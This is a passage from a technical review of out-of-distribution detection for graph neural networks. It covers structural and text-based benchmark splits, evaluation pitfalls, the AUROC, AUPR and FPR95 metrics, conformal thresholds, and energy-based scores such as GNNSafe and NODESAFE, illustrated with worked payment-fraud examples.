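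| Payment | PageRank | Personalized PageRank, starting at c | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1 |
| c | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| d | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0 |

Payment c ranks first for popularity and locality. It falls in the lower half for density because only one of the three pairs of its neighbours is linked.

The half of the nodes with the highest values is ID, and the other half is OOD. The full split has five parts:

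- 30% for training, drawn at random from the ID half
- 10% for ID validation, also random
- 10% for the ID test, also random
- 10% for OOD validation, the least shifted nodes of the OOD half
- 40% for the OOD test, the most shifted nodes

The experiments did not use the OOD validation part during training, so it served mainly as a gap between the training and test nodes.

### Results on the structural splits

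Bazhenov and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on each of eight homophilous graphs with ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). Their detector was softmax entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The percentage losses in accuracy below are relative to accuracy on the ID test nodes. On CoraML, for example, the locality split lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 72.1%, a loss of 12.3 points, or 14.6%.

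| Graph | Accuracy loss: popularity | Locality | Density | AUROC: popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonComputer | 10.01% | 21.95% | 7.91% | 88.52% | 86.48% | 44.24% |
| AmazonPhoto | 8.54% | 30.93% | 3.58% | 92.05% | 93.29% | 41.08% |
| CoauthorCS | 3.13% | 1.22% | 4.86% | 83.25% | 85.74% | 50.91% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 3.42% | 4.75% | 1.41% | 86.60% | 87.73% | 37.50% |
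| CoraML | 3.94% | 14.61% | 17.09% | 75.67% | 87.13% | 81.55% |
| CiteSeer | 0.02% | 26.51% | 8.39% | 68.01% | 89.89% | 66.90% |
| PubMed | 3.23% | 5.71% | 0.78% | 68.60% | 66.34% | 58.60% |
| OGB-Products | 2.86% | 2.83% | 0.12% | 88.50% | 88.56% | 36.00% |
| Average | 4.39% | 13.56% | 5.52% | 81.40% | 85.65% | 52.10% |

The locality split lowered performance the most on average, but the losses ranged from about 1% to 31%. Distance from the starting node may not be the whole cause, because the locality split also changed the mix of classes the most in the three graphs that the researchers examined more closely.

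OOD nodes can be detectable even when the shift barely affects classification accuracy. On CiteSeer, the popularity split left accuracy almost unchanged, but entropy still separated the OOD nodes at 68%.

On the density split, entropy detected OOD nodes worse than chance on four graphs. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to GNNs' difficulty with triangles. That would explain a value near 50%, but a value of 36% means that OOD nodes usually received the more confident predictions. One possible reason is that averaging over many neighbours makes predictions for hubs more confident. The OOD half contains hubs as well as nodes with a single link, because a hub's neighbours seldom all link to one another. On OGB-Products, where detection was worst, accuracy fell by only 0.12%.

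More elaborate training brought no clear advantage. The researchers ranked six training methods by accuracy on the OOD nodes of seven graphs. Mixup, which trains on blends of node representations, had the best average rank on the popularity split (2.1). A deep ensemble, which combines networks trained from different random starts, was best on locality (2.3) and density (2.0). Methods that look for representations common to several environments had average ranks between 3.3 and 4.7, and ERM averaged about 4. But Mixup ran in a different code framework from ERM, which may account for part of its lead. At detecting OOD nodes, plain entropy ranked first on the popularity split and the ensemble ranked first on the locality split.

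### A trade-off between classifying and detecting

Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the network by replacing the first graph layer with one that ignores links, using GraphSAGE layers instead of GCN layers, and adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. These changes make each node's representation depend less on its neighbours. The researchers then compared the new network with the old one on seven graphs and counted the graphs on which it did better or worse.

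| Split | Accuracy on OOD nodes | Detection by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 better, 2 tied | 7 worse |
| Locality | 3 better, 2 tied, 2 worse | 1 tied, 6 worse |
| Density | 5 better, 2 tied | 4 better, 3 worse |

They interpret this as evidence of a trade-off. If the representations of OOD nodes become more like those of ID nodes, the classifier works better on the OOD nodes, but entropy differs less between the two groups. The density split fits this account poorly, since accuracy and detection both improved on most graphs. The evidence also comes from only one set of changes and one detection score. A detector that uses structure directly, rather than through the classifier's probabilities, might avoid the trade-off.

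### How the cut-off changes the difficulty

The ranking of the three splits depends on how many nodes count as ID. Bazhenov and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger ID shares and obtained these averages:

| ID share | Accuracy loss: popularity | Locality | Density | AUROC: popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.39% | 13.56% | 5.52% | 81.40% | 85.65% | 52.10% |
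| 70% | 3.28% | 4.65% | 6.17% | 81.45% | 78.71% | 54.35% |
| 90% | 6.36% | 1.02% | 10.60% | 79.32% | 72.95% | 63.21% |

When 90% of the nodes are on the ID side, the locality split goes from the most harmful to the least harmful, because the training data cover nearly every part of the graph. The density split becomes more harmful because its test nodes are now only the most extreme ones, and easier cases no longer offset the errors on them.

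Bao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping*, split graphs into thirds instead. The third with the highest values is ID, the middle third provides OOD training data, and the lowest third is the OOD test set. They use three main measures:

- Triangleness is the clustering coefficient again.
- Squareness measures how often two neighbours of a node share another neighbour, which closes a loop of four links.
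- Cliqueness is the number of maximal cliques that contain the node. A clique is a group in which every node links to every other, and it is maximal if no further node can join.

On Amazon-Photo, nodes in more than 52 maximal cliques are ID, and nodes in nine or fewer are OOD test nodes. Softmax confidence reached 87.6% on this split and 80.3% on triangleness. The triangleness result is surprising because Bazhenov and colleagues report 41.1% for the same measure, with a similar score and nearly the same version of the graph. The results also differ on Coauthor-Physics, with 57.0% against their 37.5%. One possible cause is the wider gap between ID and test nodes in the split by thirds, but the two studies also use different networks and amounts of training data, and neither isolates the cause. A result on a density split is therefore hard to interpret without the cut-offs.

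### Text, links and topics in eleven networks

TextTopoOOD, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers eleven networks whose nodes contain text. The networks range in size from Cora to arXiv, which has 169,343 papers, and some come from shops, a social forum and an encyclopedia.

| Shift | Construction | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Text edits | Replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add typing errors | Full strength |
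| Blended features | Interpolate between text embeddings, as above | s = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Rewiring | Replace some edges with edges from a stochastic block model | Mild, medium or strong |
| Links by similarity | Link nodes whose texts have a chosen level of similarity | Around the 75th, 85th or 95th percentile |
| Text swaps | Exchange texts between nodes | Within classes, between classes or at random |
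| Held-out classes | Withhold roughly 10% to 40% of the classes | Random, similar or dissimilar to the ID classes |
| Time | Split by year of publication | Increasingly distant periods |

The researchers apply the text edits at full strength because many words in academic writing have no suitable replacement. An antonym can change what a paper is about, so some edited nodes may no longer belong to their original class.

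Rewiring uses the classes as the groups of the block model. Let ρ be the share of all node pairs that have an edge in the original graph. The mild setting takes 20% of its edges from a random graph in which two nodes have an edge with probability 0.7ρ if they share a class and 0.5ρ if they don't. The strong setting takes all of its edges from a random graph where these probabilities are 0.4ρ and 0.7ρ, respectively. Pairs from different classes are then more likely to have an edge than pairs from the same class, so the strong setting differs from the mild one in the kind of shift as well as the amount.

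Detection difficulty varied widely with these settings. On CiteSeer, the AUROC of TNT-OOD, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, was 71.9% under mild rewiring and 94.7% under strong rewiring. With blended features, it was 84.2% at s = 0.5 and 91.9% at s = 0.7. Mild rewiring and blending at s = 0.5 together gave 94.1%, so the combined shift was easier to detect than either shift alone.

Results also varied by network. Averaged over the shifts, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 84.3% on DBLP, a citation network, but only 47.7% on Reddit. Averages can also hide failures. TNT-OOD averaged 70.6% on Reddit with a standard deviation of 37.6 points. Since AUROC can't exceed 100%, a spread that wide means some results were worse than chance.

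### Setting up a test that does not flatter the detector

The OOD data used for tuning should be separate from the OOD test data, because a single choice made on the test data can make a failed detector look successful. On the French Twitch network, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 21.8%. A researcher who saw this could reverse the score, so that high confidence counts as OOD, and report 78.2%. The same reversal would lower the AUROC on Cora's held-out classes from 91.4% to 8.6%.

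Choosing the best result from several settings can also inflate the measured AUROC. With 100 ID and 100 OOD test nodes, the measured AUROC of a detector whose true value is 70% has a standard error of almost four points. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings with independent errors, the highest measured AUROC will be about 77%. Errors are correlated when the settings are tested on the same nodes, so the gain from luck is usually smaller.

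To test detection of an unexpected shift, the OOD training and test nodes must come from different shifts, not just be different nodes. In the splits of Bao and colleagues, the middle third shows in which direction the test nodes will differ. On the triangleness split of Coauthor-Physics, softmax confidence reached 57.0%, while a related method trained with the middle third reached 79.7%. However, the same method did slightly worse than softmax confidence on the squareness split of Coauthor-CS. On Twitch, OOD training data from the English-language network raised the average AUROC of GNNSafe from 66.8% to 95.4%. These results are relevant to a user who has examples of the expected shift, but they are much weaker evidence about an unexpected one.

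Bao and colleagues also chose settings by grid search for each split and describe no separate OOD data for tuning. The number of averaging steps in their detector ranges from 5 to 50 across the splits. Tuning on one kind of shift and testing on another is safer, as is tuning without OOD data. Wang and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on ID nodes, and Wu and colleagues chose when to stop training by the classification loss on ID validation nodes.

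A test should also come with a record of which test nodes, features and edges were visible in training. In a transductive experiment, test nodes can affect the values computed for their neighbours during training even when their labels are hidden. For example, the first mixed number for c is 3.66 when its neighbour, payment d, is in the training graph, and would be 1.00 without d.

The risk is greatest for methods that learn from unlabelled nodes, such as the one that uses a language model to pick presumed OOD examples from among them. If the test nodes are visible, such a method may train on the nodes it will later have to detect. For example, if a detector with a true AUROC of 70% has trained on half of the OOD test nodes and ranks all of these above every ID node, its measured AUROC will be 85%. None of the four studies compares the same split with the test nodes visible and hidden, so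 the usual size of the effect is unclear.

Detection results also depend on how strong the shift is. On CiteSeer, TNT-OOD scores 94.7% under strong rewiring but only 71.9% under mild rewiring. Testing several strengths of one shift, with everything else held fixed, shows where detection begins to fail. For structural splits, the share of ID nodes and the gap before the test nodes should vary separately.

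One of the splits should contain no shift. In the design of Bazhenov and colleagues, sorting the nodes by random numbers instead of PageRank produces such a split. For rewiring or blending, setting the strength to zero and keeping every other step does the same. The AUROC should then be close to 50%, and the loss of accuracy close to zero.

If the AUROC on this unshifted split is above 50%, the test has a fault. Classifiers are usually more confident about nodes they were trained on, so the ID test set should not include training nodes. Suppose half of the ID test nodes are training nodes, and the detector gives an unseen node a higher OOD score than a training node 80% of the time. The AUROC is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, even without a shift. If we tested only on a shifted split, we would mistake the extra 15 points for successful detection.

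## Measuring a detector and setting its threshold

Some metrics summarize how well a detector's scores rank OOD nodes above ID nodes across all thresholds. Others measure its results at a single threshold, which is how people use a detector in practice. A detector can score fairly well on the first kind of metric and still miss most OOD nodes in use.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 on ten payments

Suppose a detector scores ten payments, three of which follow a new fraud pattern and count as OOD. The last two columns of each row in the table give the precision and recall if the user flags that row's payment and all those above it. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD payments that the user has flagged.

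| Rank | Score | Status | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | OOD | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 8.2 | ID | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | OOD | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 6.1 | ID | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | OOD | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 6 | 4.9 | ID | 3/6 | 3/3 |
| 7 | 3.8 | ID | 3/7 | 3/3 |
| 8 | 3.1 | ID | 3/8 | 3/3 |
| 9 | 2.2 | ID | 3/9 | 3/3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | ID | 3/10 | 3/3 |

With S⁺ for the score of a random OOD item and S⁻ for that of a random ID item, the formula for AUROC is

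AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

The three OOD and seven ID payments in the example form 3 × 7 = 21 OOD-ID pairs. The top OOD payment outranks all seven ID payments, the next outranks six and the last outranks five, so the AUROC is (7 + 6 + 5)/21 = 18/21, or 86%.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Cai and colleagues compute it as average precision:

AUPR = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ,

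where Pⱼ and Rⱼ are the precision and recall at the jth distinct score from the top, and R₀ = 0. Recall rises only at ranks 1, 3 and 5, by a third each time. The AUPR is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, or 76%.

FPR95 fixes the threshold τ at the lowest value that keeps at least 95% of ID items, and then counts the OOD items that pass:

FPR95 = Pr(S ≤ τ | OOD).

A lower FPR95 is better. Accepting six of the seven ID payments would cover only 86% of them, which is below the required 95%, so τ has to be 8.2, the highest ID score. The detector then wrongly accepts two of the three OOD payments, those at ranks 3 and 5, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. This result depends on the one unusual ID payment at rank 2. In a test with thousands of ID nodes, a single node hardly matters, but the most unusual 5% of ID nodes still affect the result.

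The three measures have different chance levels. In a large test, random scores give an AUROC of 50%, an AUPR equal to the share of OOD items, and an FPR95 of 95%. An FPR95 of 92% is therefore only slightly better than chance, even if the AUROC suggests modest progress. In the synthetic tests of Cai and colleagues, for example, a density-based detector called GPN reached an AUROC of 61.1% on nodes from unseen classes, but it accepted 91.6% of them at the threshold that kept 95% of ID nodes.

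### Which class counts as positive

The meaning of "false positive" in FPR95 depends on which class a study treats as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD item accepted as ID. Some studies treat OOD as positive instead, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD items and report the share of ID items flagged by mistake. In the example, catching all three OOD payments requires flagging every score of 5.4 or higher, which includes two of the seven ID payments. The same scores then give an FPR95 of 29% instead of 67%.

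In an appendix to the GNNSafe paper, Wu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class and define FPR95 as the probability that an OOD sample passes as ID when 95% of ID samples do. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) present NODESAFE, which adds two training penalties to GNNSafe, in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*. They define FPR95 without naming the positive class, but they describe the usual threshold as one that keeps a high percentage of ID data, such as 95%, and they copy their baseline results from Wu and colleagues. The two papers therefore almost certainly use the same convention, so readers can compare their FPR95 figures directly.

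Their AUPR differs from the one defined above because they treat ID as positive there too. The published results confirm this. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of positive items. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 medical papers, Yang and colleagues report that ODIN, the detector borrowed from image work, had a near-random AUROC of 49.8% and an AUPR of 4.8% against an artificial graph. The standard split of PubMed has 1,000 test nodes. If the artificial graph is as large as the original, ID nodes make up 4.8% of the test and OOD nodes 95.2%, so the AUPR matches the ID share.

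This also explains some large jumps in AUPR. In Wu and colleagues' results on arXiv, ODIN's AUPR rises from 56.1% for papers from 2019 to 87.4% for papers from 2020, while its AUROC only rises from 54.0% to 55.8% and its FPR95 stays at 100%. AUPR probably rises because the dataset contains fewer papers from 2020, which increases the ID share of the test set.

AUROC does not have this problem. Swapping the positive class and reversing the direction of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison as it was.

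### When OOD nodes are rare

AUROC compares one OOD item with one ID item at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. The number of false alarms does. Let π be the share of OOD nodes (the prevalence), r the share of OOD nodes that the detector flags, and f the share of ID nodes that it flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 100 of 10,000 nodes are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes and 30% of OOD nodes, the detector flags 495 of the 9,900 ID nodes and 70 OOD nodes. Of these 565 alarms, 12.4% are correct, so a reviewer would check about eight flagged nodes to find one that is OOD.

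In a test with 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD nodes, the same detector would raise 3,750 alarms, and 93% of them would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both tests. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is about 94%, which many readers would take to mean that the detector is nearly finished.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD nodes. If the user flags only 1% of ID nodes, false alarms fall to 99. With the same bell curves, the detector then catches 44 OOD nodes instead of 70, and precision rises to 31%. Which threshold is better depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a wasted review.

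Wu and colleagues recommend AUPR when the two classes are imbalanced, because AUROC is not always ideal in such cases. But AUPR helps only if the test has a realistic share of OOD nodes and treats OOD as the positive class. If ID is the positive class and 1% of nodes are OOD, even random scores have an AUPR of 99%. Cai and colleagues report AUPR separately for each prevalence in their tests, which is safer than reporting a single figure. A user who knows the likely prevalence can also put r and f into the formula above.

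### Accuracy on ID nodes

None of these measures shows whether the classifier labels the accepted nodes correctly. On the arXiv data, GNNSafe's classifier was 53.4% accurate on ID test nodes. In the example with 10,000 nodes, 9,405 ID nodes and 30 OOD nodes pass the threshold. If the classifier were equally accurate on the accepted ID nodes, it would mislabel about 4,400 of them, a much larger problem than the 30 accepted OOD nodes.

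Papers should also report classification accuracy, because a change in training that helps the detector can harm the classifier. Yang and colleagues trained GNNSafe with LogitNorm, which rescales each node's logits to a fixed length during training. On arXiv, AUROC rose from 71.1% to 71.5%, but ID accuracy fell from 53.4% to 46.3%. Few users would accept that trade-off, but readers who saw only the detection results would think LogitNorm was an improvement. On Cora, however, in the test against an artificial graph, LogitNorm raised accuracy from 75.8% to 80.0%.

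High accuracy does not show that a classifier detects OOD nodes well either. In synthetic tests by Cai and colleagues, one classifier was 98.4% accurate on ID nodes, but its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 61.0%.

### Choosing a threshold without OOD data

To compute FPR95, researchers set the threshold from the scores of the ID test nodes, which they can do because they know which test nodes are ID. A shop doesn't know which of next week's payments will be ID, so it has to choose the threshold beforehand.

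The usual method needs only ID data. The shop sets aside some payments that it knows to be ID, trains the network without their labels, scores them, and takes the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold. It should not use these payments for anything else in building the detector. The network's confidence is inflated on payments whose labels were used in training, so a threshold based on them would be too low and would flag too many new ID payments. Payments used to choose between settings can cause a milder version of the same problem.

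The plain percentile also flags too many ID payments when there are few held-out nodes. With 20 held-out nodes, the 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest score, and a new ID payment exceeds it if its score is among the highest two of the 21. The chance is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%. With 1,000 held-out nodes, it is 5.1%.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects this error and turns the intended rate into a guaranteed bound. It works with any detection score:

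1. Train the detector and fix its scoring rule.
2. Score n held-out ID items. These are the calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ.
3. For a test item with score s, count the calibration scores that are at least as high, and compute the p-value p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the item if p ≤ α, where α is the share of ID items that the user is willing to reject.

If the test item is ID, its score is drawn in the same way as the n calibration scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is at most α only if the score ranks in the top ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ places, which has probability at most α. Ties only increase the p-value, so the bound still holds. The proof does not assume that the scores are normally distributed or that they separate ID from OOD items well.

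With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the user flags an item if no more than four of those scores equal or exceed its own. Flagging anything at this level requires at least 19 calibration scores, because with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%.

The bound is marginal, meaning it holds on average over random calibration sets and test items. One unlucky set of 99 scores can lead to a false-rejection rate of 7% or more. The bound also does not protect each class separately. If a rare kind of legitimate payment makes up 2% of ID payments, the detector could reject every payment of that kind and still stay within a 5% budget.

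CGOD applies this procedure to whole graphs such as molecules. In *Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that existing graph-level detectors have no statistical guarantee. Their method creates several altered versions of each graph's representation, scores each version and combines the scores into one, which reduces the effect of a single misleading score. It learns the alterations, aiming to make the scores agree while keeping the altered representations different.

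CGOD learns part of its scoring rule, so it needs two separate sets of ID graphs, one to train the alterations and one to supply the calibration scores. If one set did both jobs, the rule could fit the calibration graphs more closely than new ones, and new ID graphs would then receive p-values that are too small. Lin and colleagues describe their guarantee as control over the "false positive rate", but here a false positive is an ID graph that the detector flags, which is the opposite of the error that FPR95 counts in the GNNSafe paper.

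A similar idea appeared earlier in security research. In 2023, *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks* used conformal p-values to judge whether an input graph deviates from the original data, to detect attacks while controlling the false alarm rate.

### Exchangeability when nodes are linked

The proof assumes that the calibration scores and the score of an ID test item are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't change when we reorder them. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, so the assumption is plausible for molecules taken at random from one collection. The assumption fails if the detector later adjusts its scoring rule to the test graphs, and the guarantee then holds only if it accounts for those updates.

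Linked nodes are a harder case because their scores affect one another. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) studies this for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels for a node instead of a decision to flag it. The set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The paper identifies exchangeability as the main doubt about using the method on graphs, and shows that the guarantee survives in a transductive setting under two conditions:

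- The division into calibration and test nodes is random.
- The scores do not depend on the order of the calibration and test nodes.

The links may then make the scores depend on each other to any degree. Suppose payment c is a calibration node, its neighbour d is a test node, and both were in the graph during training with their labels hidden. Payment d influences c's score, but swapping their roles changes neither the graph nor the two scores. Choosing the roles at random therefore makes every assignment of the scores to calibration and test equally likely, which is all the proof requires.

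The same reasoning should work for OOD detection if the OOD nodes are already in the graph and the ID nodes are split at random. It does not apply to the shop, because new payments arrive after calibration. A new payment may have had less time to form links than the calibration payments, which alone could change its score. OOD nodes can also invalidate the guarantee for their neighbours. If the shop drew its calibration set before a new fraud began, the set contains no legitimate payments linked to that fraud, and averaging may raise the scores of the legitimate payments that are now linked to it.

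Gradual change among ID nodes has a similar effect. If scores follow a bell curve and all ID scores rise by half a standard deviation after calibration, a threshold meant to reject 5% of ID nodes rejects 12.6%. Recalibrating on recent payments would correct this, but the shop must first make sure that those payments are ID. Otherwise it would count the new fraud as normal when it resets the threshold.

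Cai and colleagues name controlling ID errors under explicit ways of sampling graphs as future work. A conformal threshold is still a sensible starting point for nodes that arrive over time, but users should treat its 5% as a target to monitor rather than a guarantee.

### How many OOD items the detector catches

A bound on false rejections does not limit the number of OOD items that pass. A detector that ignores its input and draws each p-value uniformly at random between 0 and 1 satisfies the bound exactly, but catches only 5% of OOD items. GPN caught 8.4% in the synthetic test above. Conformal calibration can control the false-alarm rate of such a detector, but catching more OOD items at the same rate requires a better score.

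Estimating how many OOD items a detector catches requires OOD examples. If a user has some, the same ranking argument works in the other direction. A threshold based on held-out OOD scores limits the share of OOD items missed, but only for items exchangeable with those examples. Known frauds are therefore a poor guide to new kinds of fraud. Labelled examples may also be too few to help. *CRC-SGAD* (Bai, Zheng and Zeng, 2025) reports that conventional calibration has limited success in graph anomaly detection when anomalies are sparse, and that classifiers in this setting tend to be underconfident about normal nodes and overconfident about anomalies.

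A reviewer can also check a sample of accepted nodes, but this is slow when OOD nodes are rare. In the example with 10,000 nodes, the detector accepts 9,435, of which 30 are OOD. A reviewer who inspects 300 accepted nodes at random would find about one OOD node on average, and has a 38% chance of finding none.

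## Computing an energy score from a trained network

The simplest detection scores are single numbers computed from the logits a trained classifier produces for a node. They require no OOD examples, second model or retraining. The two most common are the maximum softmax probability and the energy score.

### Maximum softmax probability

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the score we called softmax confidence in earlier sections. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for neural networks in general. We can take one minus the largest class probability so that higher values mean "more likely OOD".

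Suppose node u has logits (4, 1, 0) and node v has logits (1, 0.8, 0.7). For u, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Its largest probability is 94%, so its OOD score is 0.06. For v, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.23 and 2.01, which sum to 6.96. Its largest probability is 39%, so its OOD score is 0.61 and it looks much less familiar than u.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (104, 101, 100) would give u the same probabilities and the same MSP. The energy score, unlike MSP, also depends on the overall level of the logits.

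### Deriving the energy score

An energy-based model gives each pair of input x and class y an energy E(x, y), which is low for likely pairs. Fuchsgruber and colleagues connect such a model to an ordinary classifier as follows, with z_c for the logit of class c:

1. The joint probability of x and y is exp(−E(x, y)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total 1.
2. The probability of y given x is therefore exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−E(x, c)), because Z cancels.
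3. If E(x, y) = −z_y, this is the softmax formula.
4. Summing the joint probability over the classes gives p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

This last quantity is the energy score. Since −log p(x) equals E(x) plus a constant, an input with high energy has low probability under the model. The energy is −log 58.3 ≈ −4.07 for u and −log 6.96 ≈ −1.94 for v. In this example, v is less familiar than u by both energy and MSP.

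Step 3 involves a choice, because E(x, y) = −z_y + s(x) would give the same class probabilities for any function s. Classification training uses only those probabilities, so it fits p(y | x) to data but not p(x). Other methods train a separate energy model to fit p(x).

Some versions of the score include a temperature T. Cai and colleagues give the formula as −T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T), which equals the energy above when T = 1. A very small T gives roughly minus the largest logit, and a very large T gives roughly minus the mean logit, apart from a constant that is the same for every node. Softmax does not apply when a node can have several labels, so ML-GOOD, a detector in their survey, computes an energy for each label and combines the average with the maximum.

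Recent work still builds on the logit energy. *What Information Matters?* (2026) starts from this score and GNNSafe's version of it, then changes what information a node's representation keeps.

### Adding a constant to every logit

If we add 3 to each of v's logits, we multiply every exponential by about 20.1, so the probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls by 3.

| Node | Logits | Largest probability | Mean logit | Energy |
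|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (4, 1, 0) | 94% | 1.67 | −4.07 |
| v | (1, 0.8, 0.7) | 39% | 0.83 | −1.94 |
| v after the shift | (4, 3.8, 3.7) | 39% | 3.83 | −4.94 |

Node v now appears more in-distribution than u, although the classification of v is as uncertain as before. Yang and colleagues call this a logit shift.

A short calculation shows how much of the energy depends on the shift. For every class, log p_c = z_c + E. Averaging over the classes and rearranging gives

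E = (mean of log p_c) − (mean logit).

The first term depends only on the class probabilities. Any information in the energy beyond those probabilities must therefore come from the mean logit, which does not directly affect the classification loss.

The shift can differ between nodes because the last layer computes each logit as the dot product of a class weight vector and the node's final representation h. Adding the same vector q to every class weight vector adds q·h to all of a node's logits, and q·h varies from node to node. Under plain gradient descent, the sum of the class weight vectors keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it, because their gradients sum to zero. Other optimizers do not preserve the sum exactly, but the loss does not depend on its value.

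The mean logit may still carry useful information. The Twitch task has only two classes, so MSP and the first term of the energy rank nodes in the same order. Yet Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC on the French network of 21.8% with MSP and 57.2% with energy. The mean logit probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two classifiers were not identical, since their ID accuracy differed slightly. On the Spanish network, energy reached only 38.8%, about one point more than MSP.

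On the other datasets (Cora, Amazon-Photo, Coauthor-CS and arXiv), energy and MSP were within one point of each other in AUROC. Energy had a worse FPR95 in all three Cora tests, and in the class holdout it accepted 41.1% of OOD nodes, compared with 35.0% for MSP. These results are for energy alone. GNNSafe also averages the energies of neighbouring nodes, and most of its advantage over MSP comes from that step.

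A user who wants to find misclassified nodes rather than OOD nodes may prefer a score based on probabilities. Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that the entropy of the class probabilities detected misclassified nodes better than energy-like scores did.

### Whether training lowers the energy of ID nodes

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect low energy on ID data. According to their Proposition 1, gradient descent on the classification loss will "overall decrease" the energy of any ID node. They show that a training step lowers E(x, y) for the true class and raises it for the other classes, and they conclude that the total energy tends to fall. But the first change lowers the total and the second raises it, so the conclusion holds only if the first effect is larger.

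We can work this out for one node whose logits can change independently. Let y be its true class and η the size of a small training step. The loss is −log p_y.

- The step raises the true class's logit by η(1 − p_y).
- It lowers every other logit by ηp_c.
- Raising any logit by a small amount lowers the energy by p_c times that amount.

Adding up the effects gives

change in energy ≈ η(Σ_c p_c² − p_y).

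The energy falls if p_y is greater than the sum of the squared probabilities, and rises if p_y is smaller. For u, that sum is 0.879. If the first class is correct, the change is 0.879 − 0.936, or −0.057 times the step size. If the second class is correct, it is 0.879 − 0.047, or +0.832 times the step size. For node v, whose class probabilities are nearly equal, the energy still falls if the first class is correct (−0.052) and rises if the second or third is (+0.019 and +0.049).

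The sum of squared probabilities never exceeds the largest probability, so a step can raise a node's energy only if the node is misclassified. The rise is largest when the wrong prediction is confident.

The increase in energy may be temporary. Steps on free logits leave their sum unchanged, so if the second class is correct for u, u's energy can rise from −4.07 to at most −2.77, the value when all three logits are equal. Once the correct class has the largest logit, further training lowers the energy, eventually below its starting value. If a node's logits start out equal, its energy does not rise.

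Training therefore tends to lower the energy of labelled nodes that the network classifies correctly, which is a narrower result than Proposition 1. It may not lower the energy of every ID node, because a real network shares its weights across nodes. A training step that lowers one node's energy may raise another's, including that of an unlabelled ID node.

The argument also gives no reason for OOD energy to rise. The classification loss contains no OOD nodes, and if an OOD node has a representation similar to those of ID nodes, its energy will probably fall with theirs. A detector needs a gap between ID and OOD energy, and lowering ID energy does not guarantee one, so the evidence for a gap has to come from experiments. GNNSafe++, a variant of GNNSafe, raises OOD energy directly but requires OOD training examples.

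### NODESAFE's two penalties

Extreme energies are a particular problem for GNNSafe because its averaging spreads them to neighbouring nodes. Yang and colleagues attribute the extremes to energy having no upper or lower limit and to logit shifts, which can change the energy without affecting classification. NODESAFE therefore adds two penalties to the training loss.

The norm penalty discourages differences in the length of the logit vectors. The norm ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of a node's squared logits, and M is the mean norm over the nodes:

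L_bound = mean of (‖z‖ − M)² / M.

The sum penalty discourages differences in the total of the logits. If S is the sum of a node's logits and S̄ is the mean sum, then

L_uniform = mean of (S − S̄)² / S̄.

The full training loss is the classification loss plus λ₂[λ₁ L_uniform + (1 − λ₁) L_bound]. By default, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1, so the norm penalty L_bound has 999 times the weight of the sum penalty L_uniform.

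Nodes u and v show why both penalties might be useful. Their norms are 4.12 and 1.46, which gives a norm penalty of 0.64, and their sums are 5 and 2.5, which gives a sum penalty of 0.42. Adding 3 to each of v's logits raises its norm to 6.64 and its sum to 11.5. This shift lowers the norm penalty to 0.29, so minimising that penalty alone would favour the shift, but it raises the sum penalty to 1.28.

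On Cora, NODESAFE had a lower FPR95 than GNNSafe in all three tests:

| OOD nodes | FPR95 of GNNSafe | FPR95 of NODESAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph (structure) | 73.15% | 25.63% |
| Interpolated features | 38.92% | 23.08% |
| Class holdout | 30.83% | 29.41% |

The improvement is very large for the artificial graph and small for the held-out classes. Detection of held-out classes improved more on two other citation networks, from 36.5% to 29.3% on CiteSeer and from 36.5% to 25.0% on PubMed. On arXiv, FPR95 fell from 87.0% to 84.3%, but ID accuracy also fell, from 53.4% to 51.2%.

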